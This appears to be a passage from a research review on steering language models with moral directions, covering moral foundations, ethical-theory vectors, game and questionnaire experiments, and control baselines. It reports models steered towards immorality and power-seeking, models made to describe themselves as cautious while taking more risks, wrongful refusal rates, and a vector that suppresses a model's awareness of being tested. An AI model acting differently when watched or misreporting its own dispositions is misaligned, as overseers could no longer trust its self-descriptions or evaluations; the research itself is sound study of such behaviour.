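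The common part is the weak point in the evidence, because it has a plausible non-moral explanation in each case. It could be emotion for the foundations, a request to philosophise for the ethical theories, and recklessness for bad behaviour. Researchers could easily run the missing control for emotion by building six directions from emotional but morally neutral subjects, such as a toothache, a lottery win and a lost match, each with matched neutral sentences. An average cosine near 0.26 between these directions would suggest that the foundations share little more than emotion, while one near zero would make a moral common part much more credible.

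The foundation directions overlap with each other, as do the endorsement directions, but each set concerns only one meaning of morality. These overlaps don't show that a direction for moral content overlaps with one for rightness or good conduct, so someone who wants to amplify morality still has to choose which kind of direction to use. The evidence that steering changes a model's behavior is currently strongest for the persona directions, even though they are the least like a concept of morality.

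## What changes in a model's behaviour when a moral direction is amplified?

In experiments, amplifying a moral direction has changed models' questionnaire answers, verdicts on other people's actions, choices in dilemmas and short-story plots. Most of the changes are modest, and few experiments test what a model does over a series of actions. This gap matters because a vector can change how a model describes itself without changing its behaviour.

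### Immorality in text-based games

One early experiment did test actions. Zou and colleagues used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which a player can often get ahead by harming people or seizing power. They trained Llama 2 chat models with LoRRA, which teaches a model's weights to imitate a steering vector, and computed the targets from prompts about immorality and power-seeking. One version of each model had these tendencies amplified and another had them weakened. The averages over 30 games were:

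| Model | Immorality and power-seeking | Game reward | Power score | Immorality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Amplified | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B | Unchanged | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B | Weakened | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B | Amplified | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B | Unchanged | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B | Weakened | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Weakening the tendencies cut the immorality score by about 7% in the smaller model and 4% in the larger one, with no real loss of reward. Amplifying them raised the smaller model's score by 10% but the larger model's by only 1%, a change that could easily be noise over 30 games. These effects are small, but they are changes in the models' conduct.

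It is less clear what the models had learned to avoid. When Zou and colleagues used an immorality direction as a detector in a 33-billion-parameter model, the direction responded to threats against children, but also to the phrase "use the gun" in harmless text. BERT's moral direction produced a similar error involving guns.

### Answers to a moral questionnaire

Most later experiments measure something easier. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered both the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

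They built their vectors from a published set of one-sentence vignettes in which somebody violates a moral foundation, for example by laughing at a girl who forgets her lines in a school play. A language model generated more in the same style, and human experts reviewed them. The resulting set had over 200 vignettes for each of five foundations (all but liberty), plus 216 describing breaches of social convention that are odd but not immoral. Each foundation's vector is the difference in means between its vignettes and the social-convention ones.

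This contrast is better than one with neutral sentences, because both sets show someone breaking a norm in the same format. The moral vignettes also weren't consistently more negative in tone than the conventional ones. Average scores on an automatic sentiment scale were +0.21 for loyalty, −0.19 for authority and +0.01 for conventions. However, the scale uses fixed rules about words, so it probably misses much of what is unpleasant in a vignette such as the one where a man snickers at a cancer patient.

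The vignettes describe violations, so the "care" vector points towards scenes of cruelty. It is therefore a direction for moral content rather than rightness.

To check the vectors on ordinary language, Yu and colleagues projected onto them Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. For every base model and foundation, they found a layer at which the moral posts tended to score higher than the comparison texts. They conclude that training on text prediction alone teaches models to separate the foundations. The separation is weak, though. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base model where it was clearest, a moral post outscored a comparison text 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. For loyalty, the median across the base models was 56%.

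In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored lower than comparison texts at a third of the layers on average. Anyone steering the model at one of those layers could not be sure whether adding the vector would strengthen or weaken the moral concept. Instruction tuning reduced the share of reversed layers to 4%.

Loyalty and authority had almost the same position in all 14 models, so amplifying loyalty would probably also amplify authority a good deal. Sanctity was separate from the others in 12 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although psychologists usually group it with care.

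Yu and colleagues then had the models rate statements from the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5 while steering them. They added each vector at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, with relative strengths from −0.20 to 0.20. They calculated the expected rating from the probabilities of the five numbers instead of sampling answers, so they could detect shifts too small to change the answer a user would see.

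In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating rose almost linearly with steering strength. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly any smooth response looks straight over a short enough range, whatever the vector represents. Yu and colleagues also tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest positive slope among those with a good straight-line fit. With dozens of layers to choose from, a fairly arbitrary vector could often meet these criteria.

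The slopes are more informative, and most of the ones they quote are small:

| Model | Slope | Change in rating at relative strength 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 1.42 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 2.62 | 0.52 |

The largest of these changes was about half a point on a five-point scale. In the Qwen models the pattern was reversed, and the base versions responded two to four times as strongly as the instruction-tuned ones. The effect also varied a lot between moral foundations. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a push of the same length raised the care rating almost six times as much as the authority rating.

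### Sparse features, values and politics

Yu and colleagues repeated the test with sparse autoencoders in four models. For each foundation, they took the ten features whose directions were closest to the foundation's vector and steered with their sum. In 17 of 20 cases, the sum moved the ratings more than the original vector did.

Some of the features look only loosely moral. Those labelled "authority" included features for organisational management systems, mentions of assistants and their job titles, and polite, expert-sounding answers to questions. One of the fairness features tracked how evidence is graded in studies. If features like these contribute to the effect, amplifying "authority" partly pushes the model towards sounding official.

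A further test asked whether the effect reaches other questionnaires. The vector this time ran from authority to care. According to the psychological theory, pushing towards care should make a model value benevolence and universal welfare more, value tradition and conformity less, and describe itself as more liberal. On a standard questionnaire about values, 76% of the 84 results had the predicted sign. (The results are not all independent, since two of the six measures combine others.)

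The results were much worse for the political question, in which the model placed itself on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Only 4 of the 14 models moved as predicted, while 4 hardly moved and 6 became more conservative. Yu and colleagues describe the shifts in political ideology as aligned with the theory, but their numbers don't support that description. They also suggest that training has suppressed political self-description in the instruction-tuned models, but four of the six that moved the wrong way were base models.

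The models mostly kept their general ability when steered. Yu and colleagues gave 11 of them 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Up to a relative strength of 0.20, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points, and nine stayed within one point. One of those nine, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B, is uninformative because it scored 26% before any steering, and guessing would give 25%. At 0.40, the worst loss was 5.2 points. Steering with the sparse features lowered the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's score more, by about 3.4 points. All of these figures come from changing one token's activation before a one-token answer, so they may understate the damage from steering throughout a long reply.

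### A direction for rules that mostly says yes

The foundations concern what a text is about. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for a direction closer to an ethical theory and tried to separate it from the verdict. Each question in her dataset frames an act in terms of either a rule ("Given the social rule that…") or outcomes, and the right answer is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". All four combinations are equally common in the training set, so a probe for either the framing or the verdict gains little from detecting the other.

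In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, projections onto the style direction correlated at 0.90 with the style of the question and at 0.03 with the right verdict. Projections onto the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and at 0.02 with the style. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results. Shi cautions that the style direction reflects two ways of asking a question, and that a model which distinguishes them hasn't adopted a moral theory.

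Although the style direction carried almost no information about the verdict, steering with it did push Qwen's verdicts towards "acceptable". Shi added the direction to Qwen's activations at a relative strength of about 0.14. For questions about rules, this raised the log-odds of "acceptable" by 2.0 when that answer was right and by 2.9 when it was wrong. The second increase multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 18. Steering also made "acceptable" more likely for questions about outcomes.

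Steering raised accuracy from 0.613 to 0.650, which is 9 more correct answers out of 240. Eight of the nine came from questions about outcomes where the right answer was "acceptable". The unsteered model got only 18% of these right because it so often answered "unacceptable". Anything that made the model more likely to answer "acceptable" would have improved that score, so better moral reasoning isn't needed to explain the gain.

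Shi argues against this reading with ten scenarios in which the rule and the outcome support opposite answers. Steering raised the number of correct answers about rules from 4 to 7 and left the number about outcomes at 8, though the log-odds for the outcome questions also moved a lot. She argues that a general bias towards "acceptable" would have flipped answers of both kinds. But she notes that the model may have been too confident about the outcome questions for any of them to flip. If so, the test can't distinguish between the two explanations, and with ten questions of each kind it would be weak evidence anyway.

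The style probe did worst on new wording. It classified every held-out question correctly when the questions used the original templates, but it identified the style only 59% of the time on 32 questions that Shi wrote by hand. A simple keyword search was right 75% of the time. The direction also didn't predict which style of reasoning the model used when a prompt favoured neither style. So the vector may amplify the wording of questions more than a style of reasoning.

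### Would more of one theory be better?

Even a clean direction for an ethical theory might not improve a model's judgement. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral scenarios in four steps and used another model to score how much each step drew on each of five ethical theories. The leading theory changed from one step to the next between 55% and 58% of the time, and only about one answer in six kept the same one throughout.

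This switching between theories may be useful. In a test with six OpenAI models, accuracy, measured as agreement with the test sets' labels, was 60.8% when the models could draw on any theory at each step and 53.4% when the prompt restricted them to one. Huang and colleagues steered two larger models during reasoning and estimated that steering could reduce the switching by at most 7% to 9%. Steering strengthened the link between consistency and accuracy in Qwen2.5-72B but removed it in Llama-3.3-70B.

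Steering can also change how much a model's moral judgments depend on the circumstances of a case. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They changed one detail, for instance by making the hostages the reader's family. Most changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Steering along a direction for this sensitivity could reliably increase or decrease it.

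Which way is "more moral" depends on whom you ask. In a small survey, people also became more willing to break the rule, and a family tie influenced them more than an explicit reminder of the benefits. Most of the models were influenced more by the reminder. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal assistant might need low sensitivity and a personal assistant more. That seems sensible, but setting the strength of such a vector then requires deciding whether family should count.

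### Steering with a record of good deeds

A different approach builds the vector from a person's past conduct. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Echoes of Deeds*, asked models to choose on behalf of a character. In one example, Alex is accidentally credited €30 and can return all, half or none of it. The prompt first describes something good, neutral or bad that Alex once did, unrelated to the money.

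Psychologists have found that a good deed sometimes makes people more generous afterwards and sometimes gives them an excuse to be selfish. In the eight models, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters, a history of good deeds mostly made the good choice more likely, while a history of bad deeds usually had little effect. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B, where the probability of the good choice was 15.4 percentage points higher after a good history than after a bad one.

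The steering vector is the difference in mean activations between prompts with a good history and the same prompts with a neutral one. La Cava and Tagarelli chose the layer and token position by testing steering on a separate set of prompts. In seven of the eight models, the chosen layer was not the one where the vector best distinguished good histories from neutral ones, which is another reason to choose a layer by the effect of steering there.

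Adding the vector at every token of prompts with a neutral history, at a relative strength of 0.10, raised the probability of the good choice by up to 17.1 points, in Gemma 2 2B. Subtracting it in the same way lowered the probability by up to 16.4 points, in Gemma 2 9B. The change was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and sign.

The apparent size of the effect depends heavily on the unit of measurement. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector multiplied the odds of the good choice by 12, one of the larger effects in the study on a log-odds scale, but raised the probability by only 0.8 percentage points. The probability was presumably so close to 100% already that a user would never notice the change.

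In seven of the eight models, steering shifted the model toward the good choice more than mentioning a past good deed in the prompt did. La Cava and Tagarelli estimate that, in a typical model, steering had the same effect as about three additional good deeds. This doesn't show that steering works better than prompting, because the prompt only mentioned an irrelevant good deed. A fair comparison would use a prompt that tells the model to act honestly.

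The study's most useful part is its control for pleasantness, which most evidence on moral directions lacks. La Cava and Tagarelli built a second vector from favourable events with no moral content and added it at the same place and strength as the moral vector. The moral vector moved choice probabilities further in the intended direction than the pleasant vector in 14 of 16 comparisons, by up to 23.4 points. The moral vector never moved them by more than 17.1 points at this strength, so the pleasant vector must have pushed at least one model in the opposite direction.

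So these vectors distinguish good deeds from events that are merely pleasant. The comparison somewhat favours the moral vector, because its layer was chosen partly because moral histories had more effect there than pleasant non-moral ones. A pleasantness vector might do better at a layer chosen for it.

In five of the eight models, adding the vector also raised the probability of the moral choice on 200 items from Moral Stories, a separate collection of short moral scenarios, and subtracting the vector lowered it. Scores on six general benchmarks fell by 0.9% on average, about as much as with random vectors of the same length.

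### Virtuous stories and refused requests

In these experiments the model picks from a short list of answers. *The Straight and Narrow* reports what happened when Llama-3.1 wrote freely. Its steering vectors came from pairs of sentences that begin the same way but end in virtue or vice, such as volunteering at an animal shelter or ignoring the animals. The vector for each moral foundation is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two versions, taken at layer 17. Unlike the vectors of Yu and colleagues, these vectors represent moral rightness.

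The model then continued neutral openings, and GPT-5 judged whether each continuation showed virtue, vice or neither. The share of virtuous continuations was:

| Foundation | Vector subtracted twice | No steering | Vector added once | Vector added twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 65% | 88% | 92% |
| Sanctity | 17% | 65% | 81% | 90% |
| Authority | 17% | 55% | 81% | 87% |
| Fairness | 14% | 36% | 66% | 76% |
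| Loyalty | 17% | 58% | 69% | 61% |

Virtuous answers exceeded 85% for only three of the five moral foundations, although the paper's text reports this across the foundations. Virtuous answers for loyalty peaked at the weaker setting, and doubling the steering strength lost most of the gain. The shifts were still large, and steering towards vice worked at least as well as steering towards virtue.

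However, the outputs are stories. After an opening about an injured bird, the unsteered model wrote that something was wrong, while the steered model wrote about a little girl gently picking the bird up. A model that writes about kind children is not necessarily kinder to its users. The sentence pairs also had to contain words from a dictionary of moral terms, so the vectors may partly encode the use of words about virtue.

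A second experiment came closer to conduct by testing whether the model would help with harmful requests. Adding one fixed vector, or the average of all five, made only a limited difference. One reason may be that foundations conflict. If a son kills the man who swindled his mother, a vector that amplifies loyalty might make the killing look better. Adaptive Moral Fusion therefore sets the strength of each vector separately, with a probe that estimates how likely it is that the text shows each kind of vice:

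$$h' = h + \sum_f \lambda\,\max(0,\; P_f - 0.2)\; v_f$$

Here $P_f$ is the probe's probability for a violation of foundation $f$, $v_f$ is that foundation's vector and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. If the probe gives 0.6 for a violation of care and less than 0.2 for everything else, steering adds only the care vector, multiplied by $0.4\lambda$.

With this method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 19.66% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test of resistance to misuse. It wrongly refused 2% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest, such as one about judo chokes. Both rates were lower than without steering. Part of the improvement may come from tuning, because the threshold of 0.2 was the one that gave the lowest rates on these same tests.

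The fall in wrong refusals is hard to explain. *The Straight and Narrow* attributes it to the method's ability to distinguish harmful intent from sensitive words. But when the probe detects no vice, the formula adds nothing, and the model refuses as it did before. Steering can therefore only have prevented a wrong refusal if the probe detected vice in the question or the reply. In those cases, the virtue vectors must have made the model *more* willing to answer, although on HarmBench they made it less willing. The vectors may improve the model's judgement in both cases, but the experiment doesn't show how.

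### Do changed answers mean changed conduct?

This would matter little if steering changed a model's answers and its conduct together. The best evidence on whether it does comes from the risk-taking experiments mentioned earlier, in which Kocielnik and colleagues measured both under the same steering. They used two personality questionnaires to measure how the models described themselves. To measure behaviour, they had the models decide how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, with each step increasing both the reward and the risk of losing it.

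The researchers compared every vector with random vectors of the same size. The table gives the median effect for each source of vectors, measured in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. Anything below 3.5 counts as no effect.

| What the vector came from | Effect on behaviour | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
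| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take risks in the task | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 |

Vectors from descriptions of people passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of the 40 behavioural tests, and stronger steering didn't help. Vectors from the model's own choices showed the opposite pattern. Only vectors from instructions affected both kinds of test, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that this was mostly an effect of wording. The instructions contained cues about quantity, such as flipping as many cards as possible, and when the researchers removed these cues from the vectors, 32% of the behavioural effect remained.

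Researchers made models describe themselves as cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse, by adding one vector that changes behaviour and subtracting another that changes self-description. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

The risk study measured risk-taking, not morality, and its four models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. But its problem may also affect the moral questionnaire results, because Yu and colleagues also built vectors from descriptions of people and measured the effect with a questionnaire. In the risk study, that combination gave no information about behaviour. Yu and colleagues' results show that models can be made to *endorse* care more strongly, but it remains unknown whether those models would treat anyone with more care.

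The vectors from good deeds also came from descriptions, but they did change the models' choices. One likely reason is where La Cava and Tagarelli recorded the activations. In six of the eight models, the vector that worked best came from the end of the prompt, after the model had read the options and was about to choose. Such a vector can include the good deed's effect on the coming choice, which makes it partly similar to vectors from a model's own decisions.

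Vectors built from a model's own decisions can transfer poorly between tasks. In the risk study, such vectors kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers moved them between the card game and the balloon game. If moral conduct is similar, a vector built from honest choices about money might make a model only slightly more honest about a medical error.

For a chatbot, though, giving advice is a form of conduct, and the evidence that steering changes advice is stronger. OpenAI's experiments with the toxic persona feature, described in the previous section, changed the advice that GPT-4o gave in open-ended answers, and GPT-4o was far larger than most of the models in the moral experiments. OpenAI found the feature by comparing models that behaved differently. The same approach would probably work better for amplifying good conduct than starting from sentences about virtue.

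## Does a steering vector act through the concept it is named after?

Researchers usually name a steering vector after the texts or instructions they built it from. A "Kantian" vector might raise a model's score for Kantian reasoning simply by making its answers more philosophical, so a higher score doesn't establish that the name fits.

The usual checks can't distinguish these two explanations. Comparing the steered model with an unsteered one shows that the vector changed something. Comparing the vector with a random one of the same length shows that not just any disturbance would have had the same effect. But a random vector is neither philosophical nor Kantian, so beating it doesn't show which of those two qualities produced the effect.

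Suppose a judge rates how well a model's answers apply two ethical theories, from 0 to 1:

| What the researcher adds | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random vector | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.20, but the utilitarian vector raises it by 0.18, so nearly all of the gain comes from something the two vectors have in common. The usual checks would miss this, because they compare the Kantian vector only with a random vector, which doesn't change the score.

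### The competing-target test

In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (October 2026), Weilun Xu and Zipeng Sun turn this comparison into a formal test. Their control is a vector for a competing concept, built in the same way as the vector being tested. Kantian ethics and utilitarianism suit the test because they offer different reasons for a decision, even when they agree on the decision.

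Xu and Sun built their vectors from 64 moral situations. They gave each situation to a model with a neutral instruction to make a decision and give reasons, and again with an instruction that defined one of the theories and asked the model to apply it. Each theory's vector was the difference between the last token's mean activations under the two instructions, at layer 20 of 32. They also tried PCA and logistic probes, which gave almost the same directions.

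They then steered three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, while the models answered questions about new situations. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer for both theories. It gave 0 to 2 points each for the moral standard used, how well the answer applied it to the situation, and how well it supported the conclusion. Naming a theory earned no points by itself. Dividing the total by six gives a score between 0 and 1.

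The measure of specificity is how much better each vector does on its own theory than the competing vector does, averaged over the two theories:

$$\text{Spec} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U)\big) + \big(Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\big)\Big]$$

For example, $Y_K(v_U)$ is the Kantian score under the utilitarian vector. Both differences in the invented table are 0.02, so the specificity is 0.02.

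Averaging the two differences guards against mistaking a stronger vector for one that is specific to its theory. Suppose neither vector has a theory-specific effect. The Kantian vector adds 0.20 to the Kantian score and 0.15 to the utilitarian score, while the weaker utilitarian vector adds 0.12 to the Kantian score and 0.09 to the utilitarian score. The specificity would be 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 on the Kantian score and 0.09 − 0.15 = −0.06 on the utilitarian score, for an average of only 0.01.

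Xu and Sun used an equivalence test to judge whether two vectors have the same effect, because a small experiment can miss a real difference between them. They decided in advance that the smallest specificity worth having was 1/12, which is half a point on the six-point scale, and then checked whether the data ruled out a specificity that large.

Prompting served as the positive control. Telling a model to reason like a Kantian did separate the two scores, which suggests that the models and the scoring weren't the reason steering failed to separate them.

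### The Kantian and utilitarian vectors did the same thing

Prompting separated the theories clearly. It scored between 0.74 and 0.98 on the same measure of specificity, depending on the model and on whether the instruction included a definition.

The steering vectors did not separate them. Xu and Sun tested three ways of building the vectors at two strengths in each of the three models, and specificity was below 1/12 in all 18 cases. They repeated the test with one type of vector on 24 more situations. Over all 32 situations, specificity was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen.

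In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either discuss it with the student and follow school policy, or falsify evidence. The unsteered OLMo model chose to talk to the student and scored 0.83 for both Kantian ethics and utilitarianism. When told to reason as a Kantian, it scored 1.00 for Kantian ethics and 0 for utilitarianism. With either steering vector, its answer differed only slightly in wording from the unsteered one, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

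Some evidence doesn't depend on the scoring. At the lower strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in about a fifth of cases in Llama and OLMo and in 59% of cases in Qwen, while the two prompts never did. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these identical answers differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the answer in the same way.

The example and the Qwen figure also suggest that the vectors may have looked interchangeable because they were too weak to change much. Most of Qwen's identical answers were the same as its unsteered answer. The relative strength never exceeded 0.20 in Llama, 0.11 in OLMo and 0.05 in Qwen, and the vectors mostly moved the two scores by less than 1/12 in total.

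Xu and Sun got stronger evidence from a second set of runs, in which they added the full difference in means or twice that amount, making the pushes 2 to 12 times as strong as in the first set. At the full difference, specificity was still only 0.02 to 0.03, although with eight situations, the data could rule out 1/12 only in Llama. At twice the difference, specificity rose to 0.14 in OLMo, but both vectors still lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it more. At that strength, the answers also became noticeably less coherent or less accurate.

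### Splitting a vector into a shared and a specific part

The geometry of the two vectors explains why they behave alike. We can write any pair of vectors as a shared part $s$ plus or minus a specific part $d$:

$$v_K = s + d, \qquad v_U = s - d, \qquad s = \frac{v_K + v_U}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{v_K - v_U}{2}$$

If both vectors have length $r$ and the cosine between them is $c$, then $\lVert v_K - v_U \rVert^2 = r^2 + r^2 - 2r^2c$. Since $d$ is half of that difference,

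$$\lVert d \rVert^2 = \frac{r^2(1 - c)}{2}, \qquad \lVert s \rVert^2 = \frac{r^2(1 + c)}{2}$$

Xu and Sun measured cosines between 0.85 and 0.90. At a cosine of 0.875, the specific part makes up $(1 - 0.875)/2 = 6.25\%$ of the squared length, and the shared part makes up the other 93.75%.

In two dimensions, such a pair would be $v_K = (0.97, 0.25)$ and $v_U = (0.97, -0.25)$, where the first number is shared and only the second distinguishes the theories. Adding the Kantian vector moves the activation 0.25 towards Kant and 0.97 in the shared direction. Moving it a full unit towards Kant would take four times the strength and would also move it nearly four units in the shared direction.

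The shared part comes from how Xu and Sun built the vectors. An instruction to apply Kantian ethics differs from a neutral instruction both by calling for an ethical theory and by specifying which one. The difference in means includes both, just as the vector for wrongness in the toy example included gloom. Xu and Sun found that the shared part was more closely aligned with an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical theory than with an irrelevant paragraph of the same length. The vectors for three other ethical theories shared it too.

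The component that the ethical theories' vectors share may not be specifically ethical. Xu and Sun also built vectors for taking an economic or a legal perspective, and the component those two shared had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the ethical one. Much of a "Kantian" vector may therefore amount to an instruction to adopt a named point of view.

When Xu and Sun added only the shared part, answers became more Kantian relative to utilitarian in all three models, although the effect was clearly larger than that of a random vector only in OLMo. A researcher who tested only a Kantian vector could mistake this shift for success, and one who tested only a utilitarian vector might conclude that models can't be steered toward utilitarianism.

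### Can the specific part do the job alone?

An obvious remedy is to discard $s$ and steer along $d$. This amounts to contrasting Kantian instructions with utilitarian ones instead of neutral ones.

Xu and Sun first added the average difference between activations under the two theories' instructions, which recovered only about a tenth of prompting's ability to separate the theories. A random vector of the same length as the original theory vectors did just as well, because disturbances of that size lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. Stronger pushes along $d$ recovered between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's effect while the answers remained acceptable, compared with at most an eighth for a random vector of similar length. Even stronger pushes increased specificity slightly in Llama and Qwen but reduced coherence or accuracy, and they made OLMo run on until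 it hit its length limit.

Xu and Sun tested whether a direction averaged over many situations fits each new situation poorly. They took the difference from the very situation the model was about to answer, and it recovered no more than the average direction did.

The researchers also replaced the last prompt token's activation at every layer with the activation from the Kantian or the utilitarian prompt. The model's prediction for the next token then matched the prompted model's, but the full answers showed at most about 2% of prompting's effect. This is probably because a model prompted to "reason as a Kantian" can attend to those words each time it generates a token, while the patched model still has the neutral instruction in its context. If so, much of the gap between steering and prompting on abstract concepts comes from which tokens hold the information, and a better direction at one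 token won't close it.

The test isn't impossible for steering vectors to pass. Xu and Sun applied it to an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, using vectors they built in the same way from contrasts with a neutral instruction. The tone vectors had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5, so the specific part held 25% to 40% of the squared length. The table gives specificity for prompting and for vectors at twice the difference in means:

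| Model | Theories, prompting | Theories, vectors | Tones, prompting | Tones, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Each tone vector moved answers towards its own tone, and together they produced 25% to 40% of the effect of prompting. So a steering vector can act fairly specifically when the competing vector points in a sufficiently different direction.

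By that standard, the moral foundations look more promising than the ethical theories. Reblitz-Richardson's directions for them had an average cosine of 0.26, which would leave about 37% of the squared length specific to each foundation in a pair, similar to the tone vectors. Some pairs would probably still fail, such as loyalty and authority, which had almost the same position in all 14 models Yu and colleagues studied. It would be easy to use the moral questionnaires to test whether the care vector raises a model's care rating more than the loyalty vector does.

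Xu and Sun's results have several limits. They tested two theories in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using eight new situations for most comparisons and 32 for the main one. Nearly all the edits changed a single layer. They scored the reasons a model gave, not its verdict in cases where the theories conflict. Language models produced the scores, and there were no human ratings to check them against. With a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, prompting again separated the theories and the vectors again didn't, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first judge's at only 0.22 to 0.34.

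The most important gap is that they didn't test trained vectors, which are now the best steering vectors on AxBench. A vector trained directly to raise the Kantian score and lower the utilitarian one might well pass, but that would be much weaker evidence that it matched anything in the model's own representation of Kantian ethics.

The same problem can affect safety tests. Xu and Sun mention a vector that reduces a model's awareness of being tested, which researchers have used to reveal how the model would behave in real use. If that vector also affects a neighbouring disposition, such as caution, the steered model may behave differently from an unsteered model that believes it is in real use.

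### How demanding is a random baseline?

Random vectors are a weak comparison even without considering competing concepts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how weak in *STEERCHECK* by comparing a vector that makes Qwen3-14B stick to the truth when a user says something false against 960 other directions. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so the researchers scaled each one to change the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount.

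None of the 320 random directions had as large an effect as the truth vector, which would normally count as good evidence for it. But random directions had 26.5% of its effect on average, so any disturbance of this size apparently made the model somewhat less willing to agree with the user. The effect then rose steeply for directions only loosely aligned with the vector:

| Cosine with the truth vector | Effect, as a share of the vector's own |
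|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A cosine of 0.30 is an angle of about 73°, so directions most people would call different from the truth vector still had nearly three quarters of its effect. Random directions in a large activation space almost never have a cosine that high, so a random baseline almost never tests such directions. The truth vector outperformed every direction it had to, but many other directions would have done so too.

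However, the directions at intermediate angles came from the same training examples or from the main directions in which the model's activations vary, so they were not random. Luo and colleagues also did this analysis after seeing their main results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

### A control that keeps most of the concept

A tougher control keeps the training examples but scrambles their labels. For each pair, the researcher randomly picks which example counts as having the concept, then computes the difference in means as usual. The resulting vector should reflect the topic and style of the examples but not the concept.

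In practice, scrambling often left much of the concept in the vector. A quarter of the 320 scrambled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the truth vector. Four had a larger effect than the truth vector, and all four had cosines above 0.80 with it. Against this control, the truth vector narrowly missed the significance threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

The leak is easy to explain. Let $d_i$ be the difference in activations for pair $i$, and $u$ the direction of their average. Flipping the signs at random makes the parts of the $d_i$ along $u$ mostly cancel, but it makes everything else in them cancel too. With $n$ pairs, both shrink by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, so their ratio stays the same. Rescaling the scrambled vector to a useful strength then restores the part along $u$. The typical size of its cosine with the original vector is roughly

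$$A = \frac{\text{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\text{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

where rms is the root mean square over all pairs. For the truth vector, $A$ was 0.61 and the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.58. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because $n$ has dropped out.

$A$ is high when the pairs' differences closely follow their average, which Braun also found to be true of reliable steering vectors. So the more reliable a vector is, the more of it tends to survive the scrambling, and the harder it is to distinguish from this control. Using a competing concept as the control avoids this problem, but the researcher has to think of one.

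### Truthful, or merely contrary?

A vector can also raise its target score simply by making the model disagree with the user. To test this, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A truthful model should disagree with the user in the first prompt and agree in the second.

One study applied truth vectors to Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and measured each model's preference for the true answer in two ways. When the user was wrong, steering raised this preference in all four cases. When the user was right, it lowered the preference in three of the four. In those three, the vector seems to have made the models contradict the user whether the user was right or wrong. Most tests of sycophancy use only false claims, and such a test would have counted all four cases as successes.

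The results were different for free-form answers, which three people rated. DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right. Qwen, the only model that had passed either of the earlier measures, improved by less than 2 points. A vector can therefore look specific on one measure and not on another, much like the risk-taking vectors of Kocielnik and colleagues.

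Moral steering also needs to be tested on both wrong and permissible acts. A vector for wrongness should make a model condemn a theft, but not someone who borrows a book with permission. If it makes the model condemn both, it is a vector for harshness. Shi's direction for rule-based questions had the opposite effect, making Qwen more likely to answer "acceptable" whether or not that was right.

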